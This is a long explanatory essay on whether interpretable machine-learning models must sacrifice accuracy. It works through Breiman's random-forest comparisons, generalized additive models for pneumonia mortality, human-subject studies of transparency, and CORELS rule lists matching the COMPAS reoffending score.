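# Accuracy and Interpretability in Machine Learning: Whether There Is a Trade-off, and What It Costs to Require Explanations

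## What the trade-off claims, and what its terms mean

Machine learning makes predictions by fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to past examples. Banks use models fitted to old loans to score new applicants, and hospitals use models fitted to old admissions to estimate which new patients are in danger. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, while others combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can follow. The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the claim that the large, unreadable models predict better, so requiring a model that people can understand means accepting more mistakes.

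If the trade-off is real, a hospital that refuses to use uninterpretable models will misjudge some patients whom it could have judged correctly. If not, the hospital loses no accuracy by refusing, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept a model they cannot check.

### The terms

*Accuracy* here means how well a model predicts new cases. A flexible enough model can memorise the examples it was fitted to, so researchers hold some data back, fit the model to the rest, and count its mistakes on the held-back data. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) describes a 1970s project to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The analysts fitted their equations to five years of records, tested them on the following two years, and got so many false alarms that the project failed.

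Counting mistakes can make a poor model look good when one outcome is rare. Breiman also worked with the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. A model that predicts survival for every patient is right 79% of the time, even though it does nothing to distinguish those who will die from those who will live. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC* ("area under the curve", named after a graph that can be used to compute it). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, here a patient who died, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who die, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two who live, the patient who died has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a death and a survivor, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5,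 the same as random guessing.

A *black box*, or opaque model, is one whose workings people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives two reasons a model can be opaque. It may be too complicated for anyone to understand, like a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. Or its owner may keep the formula secret, as with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Publishing COMPAS's formula would end the secrecy, but publishing a neural network would do almost nothing to make it easier to understand.

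An *interpretable model* is one whose makers have restricted its form so that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output. The standard example is a decision tree, a series of branching questions that ends in a prediction. Breiman once grew one from court records to find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, and showed it to the state's assembled judges. One of the questions split off District N, where delays were longer. Afterwards he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judges could connect the tree with what they already knew without using statistics. Rudin warns, however, that no single definition of interpretability suits every field. Interpretable models range from those whose entire working a person can see at once to those with one light constraint, such as a rule that the predicted risk must never fall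 as some input rises.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Breiman's method shuffles the values of one input, such as a blood test, among the held-back patients, so that each gets somebody else's result, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If they barely change, the model relied little on that test. Other methods fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that an imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, people could use it instead of the original. Researchers call the closeness of the match *fidelity*. An imitation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.

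The meanings of these terms vary between fields, which confuses people who read across them. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for a model's understandable structure, whether designers build it in or analysts recover it afterwards. They reserve "explainability" for the further ability to connect that structure with existing scientific knowledge.

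The *accuracy gap* is the difference in performance between the best opaque model and the best interpretable model on the same task and data. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, Breiman found that a single decision tree got 12.4% wrong, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, got 3.4% wrong. The gap is nine percentage points, unless someone can find a more accurate tree or another interpretable model that does better.

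### Deterministic does not mean understandable

People use the word *deterministic* in two senses, and confusing them leads to bad arguments about opacity. Strictly, a system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. More loosely, people call software deterministic when programmers wrote its rules by hand instead of fitting a model to data.

Hand-written rules have a good record on explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes how early AI programs drew logical inferences over more or less readable symbols and could print a trace of their steps. They were also expensive to build and broke easily on real problems, which is why learned models displaced them. Such programs are usually deterministic in the strict sense too, which is probably why people came to confuse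 the two meanings of the word.

But many learned models are just as deterministic. Once a neural network is trained, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed, so it gives the same photograph the same label every time. Even so, nobody can follow the arithmetic that produces the label. The rule "toss a coin; heads, the applicant gets the loan" is random, but anybody can understand it. Opacity and randomness are separate properties, and a system can have either, both or neither. A short decision tree has neither, while a chatbot that picks each word by a weighted random draw has both. A buyer who demands a deterministic system may therefore still get one that nobody can understand, and may rule out something useful, since randomness improves some weather forecasts.

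The name "random forest" can mislead because only the training is random. At each branching point, the training procedure picks a few inputs at random and splits on the best of them. Once trained, the forest always gives the same patient the same vote.

### The Occam dilemma and the DARPA chart

Statisticians had argued about simplicity for decades before Breiman, but he put its conflict with accuracy in the form that people still quote. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own preferred method, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because tracing how 100 trees reached a majority is hopeless. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler is better, because accurate prediction generally takes complex methods.

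Breiman supported his claim by comparing single trees with forests on ten data sets. For the smaller ones, he held back a random tenth of the cases, fitted both methods to the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The larger ones came with their own test sets. The forest had the lower error on all ten. Both methods were almost never wrong on one data set, and the results for the other nine are below.

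| Data set | Forest, % wrong | Single tree, % wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 | 10.9 |
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| Glass | 22.0 | 30.4 | 8.4 |
| Satellite | 8.6 | 14.8 | 6.2 |
| Ionosphere | 5.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Soybean | 5.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| DNA | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 | 1.1 |

The differences vary widely between datasets. On the digits, the tree made nearly three times as many mistakes as the forest. On diabetes, the readable tree misclassified about one more patient in a hundred.

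Fifteen years later, in its call of August 2016, DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive performance and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The next day, at a meeting for prospective bidders, the programme's manager David Gunning (2016) presented *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which included a chart of familiar methods with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. The chart was not based on data. Gunning labelled it "notional", gave the axes no units and mentioned no experiment on the slide.

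DARPA was fairly candid about this. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) calls the chart a notional graph and says only that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. Matt Turek's 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, use the same label. DARPA used the chart to show bidders that it wanted methods that were easier to explain and no less accurate. Rudin still objected that the chart presented an article of faith as a result, and asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She is right that the chart is not evidence for the trade-off, since it illustrates an assumption. Breiman's table is a much better argument for the same conclusion.

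Other researchers later measured the axis that DARPA had drawn without measurements. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, tested five common algorithms on four data sets and measured how explainable end users found them. They found a trade-off that was "much less gradual" than the usual straight line and varied with the situation. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, studied models for public policy and observed no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also did not find that interpretable models were easier to explain. If people understand a restricted model no better than an unrestricted one, the restriction has no benefit, whether or not it reduces accuracy.

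### The main positions

*Improving Explanations* (2026), a paper on choosing inputs that people can understand, describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious.

Breiman thought the trade-off was general, but he did not conclude that people must choose between good predictions and understanding. He advised getting accuracy first and then working out where it came from. His main example was the hepatitis records. Logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results, was wrong on 17.4% of held-back patients, while a random forest was wrong on 12.3%. The regression's weights picked out two inputs as the most important, yet a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. Shuffling the forest's inputs to see which mattered most picked out two different ones, and a forest using either of them alone was wrong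 only 14.3% of the time. So the readable model predicted worse and would also have led doctors to the wrong variables. This is a strong argument against trusting a readable model that predicts badly, but it does not show that readable models have to predict badly, and the sample of 155 patients is small.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that there is no trade-off for most problems where the data form a table and the outcome is noisy, meaning that two people with identical entries can have different outcomes. Her reason is that noisy data allow many different models of about equal accuracy, and some of those are likely to be simple. She grants that enormous neural networks dominate for images and language. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin calls such labels "deterministic", a third use of the word, which describes the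 world rather than the system.

On this account, Breiman saw a dilemma because his simple models were too simple. They were straight-line equations, in which a risk that rises with age can never level off, and trees from his own 1984 program, CART, which used rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree as a whole. Computers can now do that search in seconds or minutes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models let the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions far more. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had reported a similar result in a published comment to Breiman at the time: a readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin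 says it is the norm.

Breiman's table slightly supports Rudin's view. The largest differences are for digits and letters, where the image contains the right answer, and the smallest is for diabetes, where both methods were wrong about a quarter of the time. But the table has only nine rows and uses one old tree algorithm, so it cannot settle the question. Part of the disagreement is also about which models count as interpretable. Rudin includes many that are more flexible than anything Breiman had in mind, and a broader definition by itself shrinks the accuracy gap.

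In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that weighing accuracy against interpretability is a value judgement less often than people suppose. On the widely shared view, which they trace to Justin Biddle among others, it is a value judgement because a less accurate model may delay a diagnosis, an opaque one may escape oversight, and statistics cannot settle which harm is worse. Grote and Buchholz reply that a real trade-off requires both that one cannot have both goods at once and that neither option is clearly better. The first condition fails wherever Rudin is right about tables of data. They think the second fails for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Accuracy plainly comes first there for now, they argue, because nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold and laboratories can check the predictions. They also know of no proof that the trade-off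 exists, and say one would be hard to construct because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition.

Their argument works only once someone has specified what the model is for, and values can influence that choice. Whether a hospital wants the best possible forecast or one that its doctors can challenge is not a purely technical question. In *Disciplining deliberation*, Fazelpour argues that a conflict between two measured quantities does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. For instance, a doctor with a slightly less accurate but readable model might make better decisions than a more accurate opaque model makes alone. Grote and Buchholz mention that possibility but doubt that the experiments support it yet. In one experiment they cite, people found a simple model's predictions easier to follow but made no better decisions. In another, readable models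 made people overconfident. However, most participants in such studies were online recruits or students with no expertise in the task and little reason to care about the answer.

Without a general proof either way, the evidence has to come from particular tasks. How much worse is the best interpretable model than the best opaque one on the same data? If the opaque model performs better, how much of what it does can anyone explain? What would people lose if a law, a court or a cautious employer forbade them to use it?

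## Pneumonia risk: an additive model that doctors can read

In one early medical case, researchers had a more accurate model and decided not to use it. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and is safer for people who are not very ill.

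Neural networks predicted best in the project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one of the project's data sets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose the regression because they judged the network too risky for real patients.

Their reason came from a different program, which learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule made no medical sense, but it was true of the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without that care.

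The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. In the logistic regression they could see it as a single negative weight, which they could change to zero or to a positive number. They could also have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they had no way of knowing what else needed repair. If pregnant women also got prompt treatment and did well, for example, the network might rate them as low risk too, which would favor sending them home.

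Ordinary testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and done well. A model that rated them low-risk therefore got a better AUC. The AUC measured how well a model predicted deaths under the care patients actually received, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without that care.

### How the additive model works

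Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia data sets with a *generalized additive model*, or GAM, a type of model that statisticians invented in the 1980s. It has the form

$$g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

The x's are the inputs, such as age and temperature. Each f is a curve that converts one input into points, and b is a baseline. E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p, and g converts p to the scale on which the points add up, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A total of 0 means a 50% risk, a total of −2.2 means about 10%, and each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

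Suppose an 86-year-old with asthma arrives with a very high fever and rapid breathing. The figures below are illustrative. The baseline and the points for age and fever are close to those Caruana and colleagues give, and the rest are invented.

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| Rapid breathing | +0.30 |
| Asthma | −0.25 |
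| All other inputs | 0.00 |
| Total | −0.80 |

A total of −0.80 converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31%. A doctor reading down the list would presumably question the asthma term, and can correct it by redrawing that one curve without changing the others. Setting the term to zero raises this patient's risk to 37%, and setting it to +0.25 raises it to 43%.

Choosing the new value takes judgement, because the data contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care for anyone to calculate how many points asthma should get. Editing the curve is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining. Without that column, related inputs such as wheezing may absorb part of the same misleading pattern, where it is harder to see.

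The curves come from *boosting*, which builds a model out of many small corrections. Training starts with every curve flat. The algorithm takes one input, say age, and fits a small decision tree to the current errors, using age alone. The tree might show that the predictions are too low for patients over 70 and too high for the rest. The algorithm adds a small fraction of that correction to the age curve, recalculates the errors, and moves on to the next input. After the last input, it starts again from the first, repeating the cycle many times. Since each tree used only one input, all the trees for age add up to a single curve that anyone can plot. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results. The error bars are wider where the 100 curves differed more.

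A sum of single-input terms cannot represent inputs whose effects depend on each other. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. To capture this, the researchers first fitted the best GAM they could, then looked for pairs of inputs that would reduce its remaining errors. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used ten. Each of the ten adds a term that people can view as a coloured grid, with one input along each side. Caruana and colleagues call the result a GA2M. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced software that made the method widely available under the name *explainable boosting machine*, or EBM.

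### How accurate it was

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also fitted models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 inputs. The table gives the AUC for each model. In the table, "boosted trees" refers to LogitBoost, which combines many small trees without restricting each to one input or one pair of inputs.

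| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model lost essentially no accuracy on these two tasks. The pneumonia results don't establish that it was more accurate, because the test set probably contained only about 470 deaths, so differences of less than 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

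Much of the lead of the GAM with pairs over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of its curves. Medical experts had divided age and the other continuous inputs into ranges for the regression. When the researchers gave the GAM with pairs those same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of the difference between the two models.

The table does not include a neural network. Caruana's later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the GAM matched the best neural networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data. But the old network had outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this data set. Its lead of 0.09 was on a different data set, which the 2015 results do not include. So the GAM closed the small gap, but it is unclear whether it would have closed the larger one.

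Additive models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a GAM with smooth curves. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. When Bell and colleagues predicted which houses would sell for high prices, their best opaque and interpretable models differed by about one point in overall accuracy. But tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, and in the quarter that each model ranked highest, the opaque model's picks were right 85% of the time and the interpretable model's 78%. A hospital with a limited number of beds would care about the same kind of difference.

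### What doctors can learn from the curves

The new pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, as expected. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients get care sooner and more aggressively, and recommended checking this before anyone used the model. These findings are better evidence for the value of a readable model than the asthma pattern is, because the researchers already knew about asthma and were bound to look for it.

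Other curves exposed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was high at both ends and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered those rates normal, and the records coded both normal and unmeasured rates as zero. The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

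The curves cannot settle such questions because they show association, not cause. The asthma curve accurately shows who died, but it would be a terrible basis for deciding whom to send home. A readable model may even make readers more likely to confuse association with cause, since a smooth line that rises with age looks like a medical fact. *To explain or not to explain?*, a discussion of explainability in clinical software, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation-based explanation for a causal one.

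Correlated inputs cause another problem. The readmission model gave one patient a 93% chance of return, and the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever and in the past twelve, six and three months. These counts overlap, since a stay last month appears in all four. The algorithm could have moved points from one curve to another with almost no change in its prediction, so a doctor should not read much into the exact shape of any one of them. The model also has 4,456 terms. The six largest added about 1.5 points to this patient's score, but going from the average risk to 93% takes about 5, so most of the increase came from terms that a busy doctor would never reach.

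The choice of algorithm can also change the curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares several ways of fitting GAMs to the same data. In one case, a boosted model differed from two other kinds of GAM on whether the data contained racial bias. All the models were readable, but an auditor's conclusion would have depended on which one they examined. Models that use fewer inputs look simpler, but they can hide a bias by leaving out the input that would show it.

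### Whether seeing inside helps people catch mistakes

The asthma story is a persuasive anecdote about experts, but surprisingly few experiments have tested whether readable models help people in general. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which only 128 included any kind of human study.

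*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that transparency could do harm. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which all the versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

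In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split between those four versions and a group with no model. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they did understand it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, even though participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

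The test for catching mistakes used a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

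The researchers suspected that information overload kept people who saw the formula from noticing the strange apartment. Two further experiments support this. When 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the last experiment, 800 people used the two-input model, and half of them got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price, but among those who got one, there was no significant difference. The warning seems to have helped more than seeing the formula.

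Bell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with participants whose work was closer to the task. They surveyed 168 education workers about a model that predicts which students will fail, and 168 people in the property business about the housing model. Each participant saw one opaque model and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Some of the opaque models came with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. Participants had to predict the model's output for one case and name the input that mattered most overall. They did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree chose the input in its top question, even when the instructions indicated a different one.

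I would not conclude from this that the opaque models were easy to understand.

All versions, even the opaque ones, came with a summary of which inputs mattered most. Each participant answered only one question of each kind per model, and some misread the question about importance. The study included no GAMs.

Doctors can also be misled by a biased model. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. The Hospitalist gives the group sizes as 226 clinicians with explanations and 231 without. Explanations did not reverse the drop in accuracy, even though they highlighted plainly irrelevant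 features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trial used post-hoc explanations, so it does not directly test readable models, but it does test the hope that doctors will spot bad reasoning when they see it.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles and found that people made better decisions with explained AI advice than with no help, but that on average explanations added little to the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

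Newer experiments with explanations written by language models have had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 72.5% of law-school admission questions correctly with explanations and 48.5% with predictions alone, while the model by itself got 60%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.6% against 69.9%) but no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did about 40% of the time either way. One plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a logic question on the spot, but can seldom do this with a medical prediction.

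Most of these experiments test people who judge one case at a time. Caruana and colleagues had in mind experts who inspect the whole model before anybody relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves. They read the regression's formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit the flaw, which they note would have been harder with a black box.

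The closest test of that use is small. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible. For example, one showed bicycle rentals rising in high winds. They gave the model to 42 people with work experience in business decisions. The participants' predictions were off by an average of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked where the model went wrong, they chose the right range only a third of the time, compared with a sixth for guessing. Everyone saw the curves and got feedback on practice cases, so the improvement may have come from common sense or practice rather than the curves.

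Many people also lack the skill to read curves. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) excluded 26 of its 83 recruits for failing a chart-reading test, though passing required a perfect score. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that even data scientists using GAMs and SHAP often "misuse" the tools and trust the results too much.

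Some doctors have nevertheless used the curves as Caruana and colleagues intended. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for redrawing a GAM's curves, and describes physicians using it to correct models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. Those physicians belonged to the team that developed the tool. A hospital using a readable model would still need doctors with the time and training to read it.

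## Reoffending scores: short rules against a proprietary score

The reoffending score COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, unlike the pneumonia network, whose complexity made it opaque. The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, is now called Equivant. COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* It rates each person's risk from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 being low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

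Experts designed the formula by hand, without machine learning. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the formula if the company published it. It needs more than 130 answers about each person but ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know the score leaves it out.

In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. Rodriguez found a wrong answer on his form. The weights were secret, so he could not show how much the error had raised his score, and he could not get anyone to correct it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case in the *New York Times* in 2017. Rudin cites her article as evidence that boards have wrongly denied people parole, but because the weights are secret, outsiders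 cannot check whether the board would have released Rodriguez with a corrected score.

Mistakes like this are probably common. If clerks get one answer in a hundred wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

Secrecy also makes it hard to settle whether the score is fair, because outside researchers cannot inspect the formula. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the apparent effect of race could have reflected effects of age and criminal history that ProPublica's linear model missed.

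### Three rules that do as well

ProPublica published its records, so other researchers could test whether the secret formula was worth having. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took the 6,907 people with complete records and predicted who would face a new charge within two years, as 46% did. Their program, CORELS, produces a *rule list*: a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. They divided the people into ten groups and fitted ten lists, each time holding back a different group for testing. Seven of the ten fits gave this list, apart from the order of the rules:

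1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three fits added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

On people held out of the training data, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge. Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also tried logistic regression, random forests and several other standard methods, and found no statistically significant differences. When they limited CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced a list of just two rules that did about as well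 as COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reached the same result with a different kind of model. Their linear predictor used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137 inputs. They also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted as well as COMPAS did. But when Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, people matched the algorithms only under conditions similar to the original. The algorithms predicted better than people on three other data sets.

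So the extra questions on the COMPAS form seem to add very little. Angelino and colleagues quote a sample form on which these questions include whether drugs are easy to get in the person's neighbourhood and whether a parent ever went to prison.

Dressel and Farid used the same Florida records, so their study does not show that the result holds elsewhere, although Rudin cites work on other data and other types of crime that suggests it does. With 6,907 people, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 0.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true difference of one point, which would mean 10,000 more wrong predictions per million people. The records also count only new charges, so they miss people who commit crimes without being caught.

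A bigger limitation is that the rule list gives only a yes or no, while COMPAS gives ten risk levels. The list would be little help to a judge who wants to detain only the most dangerous tenth of defendants. Other readable models give graded risks. Rudin shows a scorecard that adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts, such as subtracting a point if the defendant is 40 or over. A total of −1 means a 12% chance of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means 95%.

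Readable rules can also be unfair. Both COMPAS and the lists wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. A likely reason is easy to see with the lists, because they use only age, sex and prior offences. On average, the black defendants in the records were younger and had more prior offences than the white defendants (4.4 against 2.6). People can then debate whether a court should use those facts.

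### How CORELS searches

Breiman's tree program, CART, is greedy, meaning it chooses the best first question, then the best next one, and never revises an earlier choice. It may therefore miss a better tree that starts with a less promising question. Rudin complains that greedy programs can use 200 conditions where five would do. When a greedy tree predicts badly, we can't tell from that whether a better tree exists.

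CORELS instead looks for the list with the lowest possible value of

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The second term penalizes length. For the Florida data, Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included.

Checking every list would take far too long. With about 122 conditions available, there are 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS avoids most of this work by using *branch and bound*. It records the best complete list so far and builds new lists one rule at a time. Before extending a list, it calculates the lowest score that any extension could reach.

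Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, for a score of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. The search then reaches lists whose first two rules already misclassify 34.2% of all people. Later rules apply only to people who did not fit the first two, so they cannot correct those mistakes. Every list that starts with those two rules therefore scores at least 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, and CORELS can discard them all without evaluating them.

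Other shortcuts rule out more lists. A rule that correctly classifies less than 0.5% of the people cannot reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. If the beginnings of two lists contain the same conditions in a different order, only the better one needs extending. The most useful shortcut on the Florida data involved people with identical entries but different outcomes. If ten people match on every input and four of them face new charges, any list will be wrong about at least four of the ten. CORELS includes these unavoidable mistakes in its estimate of the lowest possible score.

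With all the shortcuts, CORELS typically found the best rule list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no other list was better. Without the shortcut for identical people, the runs hit the memory limit after two hours without finishing.

The proof assures a court that no better list was overlooked, but only among lists made from the conditions supplied, and only as measured on the training data. It does not show that the list will be best for new defendants, or that no other type of model could do better. Finding the optimal list also brought little gain in accuracy on these data, because CART's greedy trees predicted about as well.

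CORELS did have an advantage over a three-item checklist on New York police records of stops for suspected weapon possession. Other researchers had simplified a regression with 7,705 variables to produce the checklist, which officers could add up in their heads. One CORELS list found more than half of the weapons while selecting well under 25% of the stops, whereas the checklist had to select over 30% to find a comparable share.

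### Why many good models may include a simple one

Why would three rules match 137 inputs? Rudin's argument, that where many models are about equally accurate some are likely to be simple, builds on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in incompatible ways. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all those nearly equal models. For a class of models F, it is

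$$\{f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

Here L̂ is a model's average error, or *loss*, on the training data, f̂ is the best model in the class, and θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree is wrong 33% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, every tree that is wrong at most 34% of the time is in the set. For rule lists, *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find the whole set instead of a single best list.

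Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Their theorem compares a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it, and it makes three assumptions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model close by, within some distance δ.
- The loss changes smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
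- The Rashomon set is large enough to hold whole "balls" of models, where a ball is everything within δ of a central model.

The model at the centre of a ball has a simple neighbour within δ. That neighbour is inside the ball, and the ball is inside the Rashomon set, so the neighbour is both simple and good. For example, if K is 1, δ is 0.01 and the margin θ is 0.03, a complex model whose loss is within 0.02 of the best has a simple neighbour whose loss is within 0.03 of the best, so the neighbour is in the Rashomon set. If the set holds several balls that don't overlap, each contains a different simple model. The simple models' training errors are also a fairly reliable guide to their errors on new cases, because a simple class has fewer ways to fit the training data by luck.

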